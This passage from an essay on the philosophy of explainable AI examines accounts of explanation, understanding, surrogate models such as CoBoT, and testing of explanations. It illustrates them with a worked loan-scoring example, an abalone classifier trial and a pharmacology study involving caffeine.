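He also claims that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings give equally good predictions. In the small network, for example, doubling the weights going into unit A and halving the weight coming out of it, from 3 to 1.5, leaves every applicant's score unchanged. An applicant who sees only scores therefore cannot work out the weights. But the lender can read them in the model file, so the objection doesn't apply to anyone with access to the model.

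Páez's point about laws is better. Hempel required laws to be general, so he didn't count a statement as a law if it only summarizes a finite set of particular facts. Páez thinks a description of one network's weights is such a summary. The small network's formulas do cover every possible applicant, but they describe one lender's product, while the law that magnets attract iron holds everywhere. So the calculation is not a deductive-nomological explanation by Hempel's standard, but someone who doesn't share that standard can still accept that it accounts for the refusal.

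Páez discusses the other three accounts more briefly. Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical account to explain a network's accuracy by its training, but Páez replies that Hempel wanted to explain single events. People who know that a cat detector is reliable will expect it to recognise a given cat, but they still won't know how it does so. He rejects both causal accounts because a network's "signals" are numbers rather than physical things, so talk of its mechanism is only an analogy. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view of mechanisms and urges researchers to use life scientists' strategies for discovering them to find out how a trained network's parts are organised.

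Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, questions the choice of accounts and adds a fifth, according to which explaining means bringing many facts under a few patterns of argument. Prasetya argues that neural networks are not explainable in that sense.

### Whether an approximation can be true

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) gives the usual reason for factivity, the requirement that whatever explains must be true. Without it, people would have to accept the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a special substance, as a genuine explanation of fire. He later uses Rudin's argument that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere to conclude that no surrogate can meet the requirement. Even if a surrogate's formula gives the right answer for one applicant, it is false as a general formula.

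This conclusion holds only if someone presents the surrogate as exact. The first lender could instead tell the applicant, "For anyone whose income and debt are each within €10,000 of yours, the score is within 1 point of 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6." That statement is true, and with her figures it puts her score between 5 and 7. Approval requires 8, so her refusal follows. The argument is sound even though it uses an approximation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that approximate explanations can provide justified scientific insight if people carefully define their limits and test their reliability.

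This method doesn't always work. If the surrogate gave someone a score of 7.5, an error of up to 1 point would leave open whether the lender approved her. For a large network, it may also be impractical to find the largest possible error, because tests on a sample of inputs can miss it. Simplification alone doesn't prevent a surrogate from meeting factivity, but its maker has to do extra work and sometimes won't succeed.

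### Understanding as the aim

Páez would aim for understanding instead of explanations. He thinks a partly false account can still provide understanding, and Fleisher's defence of idealised surrogates depends on the same view. His other two reasons don't concern truth. Unlike physics students, who are expected to become experts eventually, doctors and parole officers who use a model aren't expected to become computer scientists, so the help they get has to suit what they already know. People's trust in a model also depends on their goals and how much risk they accept, so even the best explanation may not lead them to trust it.

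"Understanding" could be just as vague as "explanation", so Páez relies on philosophers who connect it with what a person can do. One of them, Henk de Regt, imagines a student who correctly says that rising carbon dioxide causes global warming, but who doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how the gas produces it. According to Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, a person who understands something can say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Researchers can test this by checking the person's answers, without having to guess what she is thinking.

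An applicant who learns that an income of €40,000 would have got her the loan still cannot say whether that income would be enough if she borrowed another €10,000. Páez concludes that explanations of single decisions tell people how to change an output but not why it changes, and that people first need a picture of the whole model. He therefore prefers global surrogates, such as small decision trees, in which a user can follow other branches and see where they lead.

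His evidence supports only part of this. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants received counterfactual explanations of a system's advice, rule-based explanations, or no explanation. The rules helped people name the factor that had decided the advice, but the counterfactuals did not. Neither helped people predict the advice in new situations. If understanding means being able to make such predictions, neither kind of explanation improved it.

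There is also a tension in Páez's treatment of truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count only *correct* answers about what would have happened, and they accept factivity for that reason. Páez objects that many such statements cannot be verified. But anyone with access to a loan model can verify them by entering different figures and reading the result, though this may be impossible for the climate or the economy. Testing whether a person understands a machine-learning model therefore also tests whether their conclusions about it are true. Those conclusions have to be true even if the surrogate the person used contains falsehoods.

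### Models of a model

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares the simplest surrogates to the extremely simple and highly idealised toy models that scientists use, such as the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. The Lotka–Volterra model describes animals, just as a more detailed model of them would, but a toy surrogate describes another model. That model may not describe any causes in the world, since most machine-learning models are built only to find correlations that help with prediction.

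One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a black-box model that rates patients' risk of type II diabetes. In their study, participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that a patient could learn from the tree that lower cholesterol and less tobacco would affect her rating. The tree is evidence about her rating rather than her health, and Páez accepts that toy surrogates do not provide causal information on their own.

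He also argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the usual kinds of idealisation. Galilean idealisations are simplifications that scientists make because a calculation is too hard and hope to remove when they have better computers or mathematics. Nobody plans to remove the simplifications from a toy surrogate, because that would turn it back into the black-box model, just as restoring the loan surrogate's missing term turned it into the lender's formula.

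Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that actually make a difference, much as in the minimalist practice Sullivan uses to judge LIME. Páez says that surrogates cannot do this because many equally accurate surrogates use different features, and there is no ground truth to choose between them.

This second argument is weak. His evidence for many equally accurate models comes from Benjamin Letham and colleagues, who fitted lists of rules for predicting strokes directly to data. Another of his main examples, a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, also came directly from data. Both are readable models of the kind Rudin recommends, and neither approximates a black-box model. A surrogate does have a ground truth, which is the black-box model. If one tree uses debt, another uses housing, and both match the black-box model's outputs, a developer can change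 an applicant's housing, run that model again and see whether the output changes.

Páez also argues, independently of this argument, that how well a surrogate represents a model depends on the surrogate, the model, and who is using the surrogate and for what purpose. A decision tree that is too crude for a developer looking for faults may be just right for a patient. So a developer cannot tell by looking at a surrogate whether it is simple enough, and Páez refuses to call one a toy model until researchers have tested it on users. Such tests are uncommon. He cites a survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, who found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

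### Defining understanding by abilities

To test understanding, researchers have to decide which abilities count. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) sort these abilities into six groups: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They chose the groups after comparing how philosophy, psychology, education and computer science describe understanding. They want a definition that works across those fields, covers different situations, allows measurement and connects understanding to goals such as fairness.

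Speith and colleagues give the example of a company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant may want to understand her own result. The hiring manager needs to know how the system uses information about applicants if the company is to hold him responsible for his choices. The developer needs to know how the code produces the ranking in order to improve it. Speith and colleagues think a demand for "sufficient understanding" is too vague to cover all three, and that saying which ability each person needs is more useful.

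The loan surrogate shows why it helps to assess these abilities separately instead of using a single measure of "understanding". The applicant can use the surrogate to predict what a small rise in income would do to her score, but it does little to help her judge whether the lender treats debt fairly. A developer who wanted to redesign the model would need the real formula.

Testing people's abilities is also safer than asking them whether they understand. Speith and colleagues cite Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who tested people's understanding of everyday objects by asking them to explain the objects with diagrams, and found that people consistently overestimated how much they understood.

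One objection is that a person can have an ability without understanding anything. If the lender put its model on a website, the applicant could predict every decision by typing in figures, without learning the reasons for any of them. Speith and colleagues claim only to give researchers something to measure, not to define understanding. Researchers can also use their approach to test several abilities at once, which would show that the applicant can predict decisions but can't explain them in her own words.

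### Trained models as mathematical objects

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, thinks it is a mistake to treat a network as something like a natural system, as all the accounts so far do. He starts from the idea that a trained model is a mathematical function, or an approximation of one, and that people who ask about its behaviour want to know about that function. He then considers the model as software. The same program can run on many machines, and a machine can run it wrongly, so the program cannot be identical with what happens in any particular machine. He concludes that it is an abstract object. Abstract objects have no causes or effects, so strictly speaking no explanation of a model's output can be causal.

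The natural objection is that a running model is a physical process, and developers intervene on it all the time. In the small network, a developer could stop the calculation for the refused applicant, change unit A's signal from 1 to 2 and let the calculation continue. The score would be 5 instead of 2, and the applicant would get the loan. This looks like an ordinary experiment on a cause.

Buijsman accepts that the computer is a physical system with causes inside it. He regards such an experiment as a convenient way to find out what the formulas give when A is 2, a mathematical result the developer could also have worked out with a pencil. The machine and the mathematics agree as long as there are no bugs or faults, and he takes that condition as a sign that the two are different.

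A hardware fault shows that he is right about this. Suppose a damaged memory chip changes the applicant's debt from 2 to 0 during the calculation. Unit A then passes on 3, B passes on nothing, and the lender approves her with a score of 9. The damaged chip explains why she got the loan but nothing about the model, which still gives a score of 2 for her real figures.

The same example limits what his argument establishes. When the applicant asks why the lender refused her, she is asking about an event that happened on a particular day and had causes, including the figures she entered. A developer who asks why the model gives 2 for an income of 3 and a debt of 2 is asking about a function. "Because the debt is €20,000" can answer both questions while the machine works properly, so it is easy to overlook the difference between them.

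Little changes in practice for most explanation methods. Buijsman keeps the idea that an explanation shows how an output would differ if something else had been different, and drops only the claim that the difference is causal. He also finds that changes to a model's inputs meet James Woodward's conditions for an intervention once the word "cause" is removed from those conditions. One of them is that a change to one variable may affect the result only through that variable.

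A mathematical reading creates a new problem, because equations can be solved in either direction. In the first lender's formula, a debt of 2 and a score of 6 together imply an income of 3. By the same formula, if the score had been 8 with the same debt, the income would have been 4. Yet nobody would say that the applicant earns €30,000 because her score is 6. Programs that search for counterfactual explanations make this kind of backward calculation, so it often has a definite answer. Buijsman replies that a program has an order, since any machine that runs it computes the score from the income and never the reverse. This gives the explanation a direction, but he admits that the direction comes from the causal steps in real machines. His account therefore depends on causes more than it first appears to.

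It works best for facts that no experiment on a machine could change. Buijsman cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about fairness. As he states it, a model usually cannot flag the same share of people in two groups while also being equally accurate in both about those who should be flagged and those who should not. To see why, let p be the share of a group that would default on a loan, t the share of defaulters that the model flags, and f the share of other people that it flags by mistake. The model then flags

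p × t + (1 − p) × f

of the group. If t and f are the same for both groups, the shares it flags differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (t − f).

This gap is zero only if both groups default at the same rate, or if the model flags defaulters and non-defaulters at the same rate. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other would default, and the model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of non-defaulters in each group. It will flag 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. This arithmetic explains to a regulator why the lender doesn't simply remove the gap, without mentioning a cause, a mechanism or how the lender trained the model.

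### Which disputes matter for design

Räz expects variety of this kind and does not try to remove it. People want to understand many things about models, and there are many theories of explanation, but he sees no reason why the two should correspond. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory, so a researcher cannot show that an explanation is good by showing that it fits one. Räz still thinks that the question limits what counts as an answer. If someone asks which applications close to hers would have succeeded, the answer must give facts about the model's behaviour near her case. He hopes that researchers can eventually draw up a limited set of reasonable questions, with acceptable answers to each.

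If he is right, several of these disagreements are mostly about words. Erasmus and colleagues would say that a complete list of weights explains an output even if nobody can understand the list, and Páez would say that it doesn't. But both want to give people something they can follow, and a programmer could not tell their instructions apart. The dispute over Buijsman's claim that explanations are mathematical is also largely about words, since he keeps the existing methods.

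The dispute over factivity affects how researchers study surrogates. Those who think explanations must be true will investigate how wrong a surrogate can be and where, while those who think explanations only have to be useful will test what borrowers can do with one. Räz holds that an explanation needs to be both based in fact and understandable, and that improving one quality often damages the other, so researchers with limited money have to decide how much of each they want.

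Páez prefers global surrogates, and if people cannot use a single counterfactual without some picture of the whole model, lenders should give applicants a small decision tree along with the counterfactual. If trained networks do contain mechanisms, researchers have a reason to study how the networks work internally instead of only imitating their outputs. The word "mechanism" matters much less than whether that work lets people predict and change what a network does.

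Räz demands that people label idealisations as such, which all sides could accept. He warns that the labels often disappear when others reuse the work. For the loan surrogate, the label would be the sentence that gives its margin of error, and a developer could build the software to show that sentence whenever it displays the formula.

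## What makes an explanation good

With a margin of error, the refused applicant can judge how far to rely on the surrogate 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6. But she would still have to work out for herself, from the formula, why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, who earns the same.

People who judge the formula as a scientific model will ask how well it fits the lender's model, whether its maker has stated its limits and whether it has survived serious tests, while those who judge it as an everyday explanation will ask whether it answers her question. An explanation can meet either standard and fail the other.

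### Two standards

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe seven faults an explanation can have and illustrate each with an invented credit-scoring example. They don't sort the faults by standard, but most of the examples clearly fail one of the two standards.

| Fault | Example | Standard it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The bank cites employment stability, which its model doesn't use | Scientific |
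| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP on one case pick out different features | Scientific |
| Irrelevant | The bank lists every feature, though most had no effect | Everyday |
| Incoherent | A lay applicant receives SHAP values | Everyday |
| Unnecessary | An applicant receives a list of 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough | Everyday |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold | Neither |
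| Cherry-picked | The bank cites income, job tenure and loan size, and hides that the model would have approved a man | Neither |

The explanations in the last two examples are true of the model and answer the applicant's question. Revealing the threshold is a fault only from the bank's point of view, and Wachter and colleagues recommend such counterfactuals for the applicant's benefit. The cherry-picked explanation is more serious because it hides discrimination even though it meets both standards. Nobody knows how common each fault is, and Martens and colleagues ask researchers to find out.

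They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, her own picture of how the thing works. They call the search for a good explanation an ill-defined problem because the fit depends on who she is, what she wants and her circumstances. By this definition alone, explanations that agree with people's mistakes would also count as good. They warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because its explanation doesn't conflict with what the doctor already believes. So a good explanation must also be faithful to the machine-learning model.

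In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) recommend separate tests of the information people receive, the understanding they gain and the goals they reach. Measuring fidelity tests only the information, as does asking people in a questionnaire whether an explanation was satisfying. Testing only the goals can also mislead, because an explanation may increase trust just by looking like a justification.

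### Consistent explanations

Agreement between explanation methods with different weaknesses can be some evidence that an explanation is correct, since such methods are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) turn this idea into two criteria.

Their criterion of explanatory robustness compares methods that have the same purpose. The methods should give the same explanation of the same case, and different explanations of different cases. Explanation method robustness concerns a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass this test alone before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence. They write the requirement about similar cases as

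if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ.

Here z₁ and z₂ are two cases together with the model's outputs, and X(z) is the method's explanation of a case. The distance d′ measures how much two cases differ, and d measures how much two explanations differ. People choose the tolerances ε and δ to suit the context.

Popular methods have failed both halves of the single-method test. In one experiment, researchers added a constant to every input of a network without changing its predictions, but several kinds of saliency map changed. Other researchers found that saliency maps for trained networks looked very similar to maps for untrained networks with random weights, which makes such maps poor evidence of what a network has learned.

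The requirement about similar cases can also count against a correct explanation. The second lender's small network computes

score = 3 × max(0, income − debt) − max(0, debt − 1).

Suppose two applicants each owe €20,000, and one earns €21,000 while the other earns €19,000. A small raise helps the first applicant at a rate of 3 points per €10,000 but does nothing for the second. A gradient method would correctly return 3 and 0, so two nearly identical people would get very different explanations. The lender could allow this by loosening the tolerances where the network's behaviour changes abruptly, but it would first need to find those places, which is the sort of thing people want an explanation method for.

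Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, and treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient. The example suggests that the criteria aren't even necessary unless people choose the tolerances well. Their study is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to test whether explanations that meet the criteria are more often correct. People with access to the model can more directly test claims about how an output depends on the inputs by running the model.

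### A scientific theory of a black box

Sebastian Müller and colleagues propose keeping a permanent record of such runs. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, they argue that developers should build one surrogate from the record and maintain it as long as the black-box model is in use. Different people could then consult the same surrogate instead of running a new explanation method for every question.

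They take their standard from constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. He thinks that science can aim for theories that are right about everything observable, whereas many philosophers think that a good theory of electrons should also describe electrons as they really are. On his view, scientists who accept a theory believe that it is right about everything observable and commit to working with it. If two theories do equally well, a scientist may prefer the simpler one because it is more useful, but its simplicity is no reason to think it true.

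This suits people who want to use a surrogate without claiming that it reveals a network's hidden reasoning. The comparison with electrons is loose, though, because a developer can read a network's weights.

Müller and colleagues derive three obligations from van Fraassen's account:

1. The surrogate must agree with the black-box model on every recorded observation.
2. When a new observation conflicts with the surrogate, its maintainers must revise it by a procedure they have set out in advance.
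3. They must document their assumptions, choices and revisions well enough for an outsider to check and maintain the surrogate.

### How CoBoT builds a surrogate

To show that someone can meet these obligations, Müller and colleagues wrote an algorithm called the Constructive Box Theoriser, or CoBoT. Its surrogate consists of boxes. A box gives a range for each of a few features and a label, such as "income from 3 to 5 and debt from 1 to 2: approve". CoBoT handles one case at a time:

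1. It runs the black-box model on the case and records the output.
2. It runs LIME and keeps the features that count most in favour of that output, up to a limit of three.
3. It looks up the boxes it already has for that set of features. If there are none, it creates a box that contains only this case.
4. If an existing box contains the case and has the right label, it changes nothing.
5. If no box contains the case, it creates a box for the case alone and tries to merge it with others.
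6. If a box contains the case but has the wrong label, it breaks that box into one box for each recorded case inside, then tries to merge them again.

CoBoT merges the two closest boxes with the same label, undoes the merge if the result overlaps another box, and repeats until no more merges are possible. If two cases have identical values for the same selected features but different outputs, no set of boxes can separate them, so CoBoT raises the limit on features by one and rebuilds the surrogate from the whole record.

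The first lender's model, which multiplies income by (4 − debt), shows how this works. Suppose LIME always selects both income and debt. The lender approves the applicant's neighbour, who has an income of 3 and a debt of 1, and another borrower with an income of 5 and a debt of 2. CoBoT joins them in a box covering incomes from 3 to 5 and debts from 1 to 2. Then the original applicant applies, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2. She falls in a corner of the box, but the lender refuses her. CoBoT breaks up the box, leaving each of the three people in a separate one. It cannot rejoin the two approved borrowers because any box containing both of them would also contain her.

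### The abalone trial

Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. A fish farmer might use such a network to estimate whether a batch is old enough to harvest. The tested network takes seven features as input and has four hidden layers of 32 units each. It classified 64% of the validation data correctly.

After 4,177 observations, the surrogate agreed with the network on all of them. It had only 20 boxes, which covered 16 sets of features, and two of the boxes contained a single case each. CoBoT revised the surrogate 187 times, or for 4.5% of the observations, and never had to raise the limit above three features.

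The perfect agreement is expected, because CoBoT is designed to guarantee it. The 4.5% is more informative. The surrogate was tested on each abalone before CoBoT took that abalone into account, and it passed about 95.5% of these tests, even though the figure includes early tests, when it had seen very few cases.

These tests were easier than they may seem, because CoBoT runs the network to get its output before predicting that output. It then runs LIME for that output, using 5,000 artificial variants of the case, so the features LIME selects can carry information about the output. With 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of features, at least 12 sets must have exactly one box, and all the abalones within any one of those sets have the same label. Much of the surrogate's success may therefore come from LIME's choice of features rather than from the boxes. LIME also samples its variants at random,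 so a second run could assign the same abalone to a different set.

The trial also shows how a surrogate can meet a demanding scientific standard and still fail as an everyday explanation. Müller and colleagues do not regard the surrogate and its record as an explanation, but expect people to get explanations by querying them, and provide three example programs for this. When a person asks why an abalone is in one class and not another, one program returns the abalone's box and the nearest box with a different label for the same set of features. For the 12 or more sets with a single box, there is no other box to return, so the program cannot answer that question about those abalones, even though the surrogate agrees with every observation. Where there are several boxes, the nearest alternative may not be the one the person has in mind, although Müller and colleagues say that someone could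 adapt the program to search for a particular class.

### Whether perfect agreement is the right demand

Requiring perfect agreement is too strict if it rules out useful approximations. The linear loan surrogate would fail this requirement, even though its maker could describe the pattern in its errors. The requirement can also make a surrogate hard to read. The boundary between approval and refusal in the lender's model is curved, and boxes have straight sides, so CoBoT may need more and more boxes as applicants near the boundary accumulate. Müller and colleagues say that agreement takes priority when it conflicts with ease of use.

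A maintainer could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the short loan formula and stating its margin of error. This more modest claim would meet the first obligation because it would agree with every possible observation in the stated range. The framework allows this because it doesn't require a surrogate made of boxes.

The demand is also too weak, because a list of past cases and their outputs would meet it without predicting the next one. Before the refused applicant applied, the box covering incomes from 3 to 5 and debts from 1 to 2 agreed with every case on record. If her neighbour had read it and borrowed another €10,000, he would have expected approval for his next loan and been refused. CoBoT's query programs run the black-box model first and revise the surrogate if it is wrong, which protects people who ask about their actual case but not someone who uses a box to plan for a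 case nobody has tried.

Van Fraassen's original standard is harder to meet than the version Müller and colleagues adopt, because it also covers observable events that nobody ever observes. They suggest adding observations, such as LIME scores, to rule out surrogates that match the outputs in different ways. This narrows the choice but still tests surrogates only on recorded cases.

Tests on new cases would help more. If a surrogate agreed with the black-box model on all 300 randomly chosen new applicants, its maintainer could be about 95% confident that it disagrees with the model for no more than 1% of the population sampled. For most uses, requiring tests like this one and allowing stated errors on past cases would be better than requiring perfect agreement on past cases. The maintainer would have to repeat the tests whenever the lender retrained its model, because the record describes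 only one version.

### Tests that separate rival explanations

A test is most useful when competing explanations predict different results. Robert Brown, for example, saw pollen grains moving about in water, which might have been due to a vital force in living things. He then tried lifeless material and saw the same movement, which ruled out that explanation. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, want people to test explanations of machine learning in this way. They defend two theses:

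1. As part of a wider research process, the outputs of explanation methods can help scientists understand the world as well as the model.
2. For this to happen, people must make the outputs, or the explanations based on them, testable.

Boge and Mosig warn against "just-so stories", a term biologists have used to criticize some accounts of evolution. With enough imagination, someone can invent a use for any trait and claim it evolved for that purpose. A developer can likewise find a plausible story for almost any saliency map. Boge and Mosig follow the philosopher Heather Douglas, who considers an explanation scientifically suspect if it leads to no testable predictions.

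They describe a good test using a measure of explanatory power from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. Leaving out background evidence, the power of a hypothesis H to explain a result E is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. In a good test, both rivals account for the earlier evidence, but one strongly explains the new result and the other strongly explains its absence.

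Suppose again that renting and debt always go together among the applicants. A developer doesn't know whether the black-box model uses housing or debt, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. She changes one applicant's housing but not their debt, and runs the model again. She expects the score to stay the same with 99% probability if the model uses debt, and with 1% probability if it uses housing. If the score stays the same, the probability that the model uses debt rises to 99%. The explanatory power of the debt hypothesis is then (0.99 − 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01) = 0.98. The housing hypothesis would have the same power to explain a change in the score.

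This test explains the lender's model. Boge and Mosig are more interested in learning about the world, and they point out that this doesn't always require knowing how a model works. Particle physicists found that adding certain physical quantities to a network's training data hardly improved its performance, but removing all information about them ruined it. So the network had learned those quantities from the data by itself, although the physicists did not find out how.

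### Caffeine in drugs that act on two targets

The best example of testing in *Put it to the Test* comes from pharmacology. A drug compound typically works by binding to a large molecule in the body, called its target. Some compounds act on two targets, which can be useful in treatment, and chemists want to know which parts of a compound's structure are responsible. Feldmann and Bajorath trained classifiers to tell single-target from dual-target compounds for one pair of targets, then tested them on a different pair. The classifiers usually did no better than guessing, which suggests that no structural feature marks dual-target compounds in general.

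In a later study, Feldmann and colleagues looked for features that matter for particular pairs of targets. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and used Shapley values to find the features that counted most towards a "dual-target" prediction. They then ranked the features that came up most often and marked them on diagrams of the molecules. In several cases, the marked atoms formed a recognisable unit, which in two compounds was caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contain caffeine, which is further evidence that their predictions depended on it.

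So far, this finding was only about the models. To find out whether caffeine matters in real compounds, the researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a separate class of molecules, built around caffeine, that acted on both monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection between caffeine and dual-target behaviour is the only reasonable explanation left.

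That conclusion is too strong. The misclassified compounds contain caffeine but count as single-target, so caffeine alone does not seem to be enough to make a compound act on both targets. The literature search found a supporting case, but it didn't compare compounds with and without caffeine, so it provides little evidence about whether caffeine makes the difference. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest better tests. Chemists could alter the caffeine part of a compound and see whether it still acts on both targets, or compare many varied compounds that contain caffeine with many that do not. The case supports a modest form of their first thesis, since Shapley values led researchers to a hypothesis worth testing. They consider this case stronger than their examples from tumour images, where the explanations concerned the model or relied on a mechanism researchers already knew.

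### From the model to the world

Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" An explanation method might answer the first question, but the second is about the applicant's life and the causes of default. They say that even data scientists with experience in causal research have trouble keeping the two questions separate.

Scientists face the same problem when they use a model to study nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together show how a phenomenon works. They describe a chain,

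f ← h* ← g*,

in which f is the phenomenon, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. To check reliability, scientists compare the model's predictions with what happens in the world. To check faithfulness, they compare the explanation with the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

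Even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it can leave the cause of an outcome unknown. Suppose that, among a lender's borrowers, losing a job always leads to default and late phone bills, and nothing else causes either. A model could then predict every default from late phone bills alone, and an explanation could describe this with perfect accuracy. But late phone bills do not cause default. If a charity paid these bills on time for borrowers who had lost their jobs, the model would predict that they would repay their loans, and they would default anyway.

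Oh and Jin apply the argument to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits as well as to LIME and SHAP. A better account of the circuits gives more information about the network, but that alone doesn't show that anything in nature works the same way. Similarly, Boge and Mosig point out that DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, but its success doesn't reveal the mechanism by which they fold.

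The argument depends on what counts as a test of reliability. If the lender also tested its model on borrowers whose phone bills a charity had paid, the model would fail. To stay accurate no matter how people changed its inputs, a model would have to capture the effects of those changes, so a faithful explanation of it would reveal something about causes. Oh and Jin would probably reply that such experiments are outside evidence, since they include interventions on the phenomenon in their list of what scientists must add. The disagreement would then be partly about words, but on either view, accuracy on ordinary data is not enough to establish a cause.

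They distinguish two claims that a scientist might make from a faithful explanation. The stronger claim is that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes, and reliability and faithfulness cannot justify it. The weaker claim is that the phenomenon might work that way, but even this needs some outside support, such as an established theory, similar evidence from systems scientists already understand, or a way to test the idea. Without that support, nobody can tell whether the model uses a real feature of the phenomenon or an accident of its training data.

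In the pharmacology study, Shapley values and knowledge of chemistry made caffeine a reasonable candidate, and the 2008 study added independent support. Chemists would still need to alter the molecules to show that caffeine is the cause. Oh and Jin don't say how much outside evidence scientists need before they may move from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

The abalone network was wrong about a third of the time on validation data, so a surrogate that always agrees with it will repeat its mistakes. A farmer can use the surrogate to find out why the network put a batch in a certain class, but would need other evidence to know whether the animals are that old. Likewise, a lender can truthfully tell the applicant that its model rejected her application because she owes €20,000. To also tell her that this debt makes her likely to default, the lender needs evidence about borrowers, such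 as whether people like her default less often after someone pays off part of their debt.

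## Who the explanation is for

A borrower, a developer and a regulator can all ask for an explanation of the same model and need different things from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues base part of their argument on this difference. They claim that a surrogate model helps experts who know where it is unreliable, but can mislead lay people who take it for an account of how the original model works.

The claim conflates training with knowledge of the surrogate's limits, and the second matters more. A statistician who has the loan surrogate but doesn't know its margin of error could easily trust it when it wrongly approves someone who earns €60,000 and owes €30,000. An applicant with no training who knows that the surrogate holds only within €10,000 of her own figures has a reason not to use it for that person.

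Put that way, the claim is close to a truism, since nobody who knows a surrogate's limits is misled about them. Researchers need to test whether trained people know the limits of the tools they use, or notice when something has gone wrong.

### Four recipients and their questions

A developer asks whether the model works as intended. She would want to know, for example, that a higher income lowers the score of anyone who owes more than €40,000. At a debt of €50,000, raising income from €30,000 to €60,000 takes the score from −3 to −6. The lender refuses these people either way, but the pattern suggests that the formula is badly built. The applicant's surrogate doesn't show this pattern, because its weight for income is fixed.

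A loan officer must decide whether to follow the model's score in a single case, so it helps her to know what the model leaves out, such as an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. An auditor looks at all the applicants together and asks whether the model treats some groups worse than others and, if so, whether the lender can justify that. The refused applicant asks why the lender turned her down, whether it had the right figures, and how she can dispute the decision.

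Needs also differ within a single profession. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, point out that emergency doctors look for an immediate cause they can treat, while doctors in preventive medicine look at habits and inherited risks. Physicians need enough causal detail to justify a treatment, and patients need an account in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes. Mattioli and Pelillo conclude that no single form of causal information is enough for medical AI. A feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor needs a counterfactual or a mechanism to justify an intervention.

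### Explanation relative to a recipient and a purpose

If needs differ this much, it may be a mistake to ask whether a surrogate is an explanation without saying for whom. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) include the audience in their definition of explanation. Much like Miller, they treat explaining as something one person does to help another understand. They treat understanding as the ability to draw the inferences a purpose requires. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it.

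Under their definition, a phenomenon P is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A in a conversational context C to the extent that S can give A information that enables A to draw the inferences about P needed for the purposes that matter in C. Anyone who claims a model is explainable should therefore be ready to say who the audience is, what it wants to do, what inferences that requires, what information would support those inferences, and who will supply the information.

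Nyrup and Robinson apply these questions to a model that a military hospital in Beijing has used in its daily work to predict whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients outside the training data. Doctors had given eight of the patients who later recovered scores below the legal threshold at which a family may withdraw life support, and the model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. Its developers claimed that it had good interpretability because it showed physicians and scientists how much each predictor mattered. That may help a scientist who studies recovery, but a family deciding about life support would also need to know how often the model is wrong about patients like their relative.

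The loan surrogate passes the test if the applicant is asking about a rise in income alone, but fails it if she is deciding whether to borrow more for a better-paid job, even though her lack of training is the same in both cases. On this view, the opposition between scientific models and explanations is too sharp, since a scientific model explains something to anyone who can draw the right inferences from it for their purpose.

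In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a later version of the framework, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) treat explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. They judge an explanation by how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances, as well as by how faithful it is to the model.

Explanatory pragmatism does not settle whose purpose should count. In the 2022 version, the people discussing whether a model is explainable set the purpose, and they need not be the people who receive the explanation. A lender's managers might decide that the purpose is to get applicants to accept decisions without calling the helpline. The framework does bring disagreements about purpose into the open, which Nyrup and Robinson regard as an advantage, but someone still has to resolve them.

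### Explanations for people and explanations for checking models

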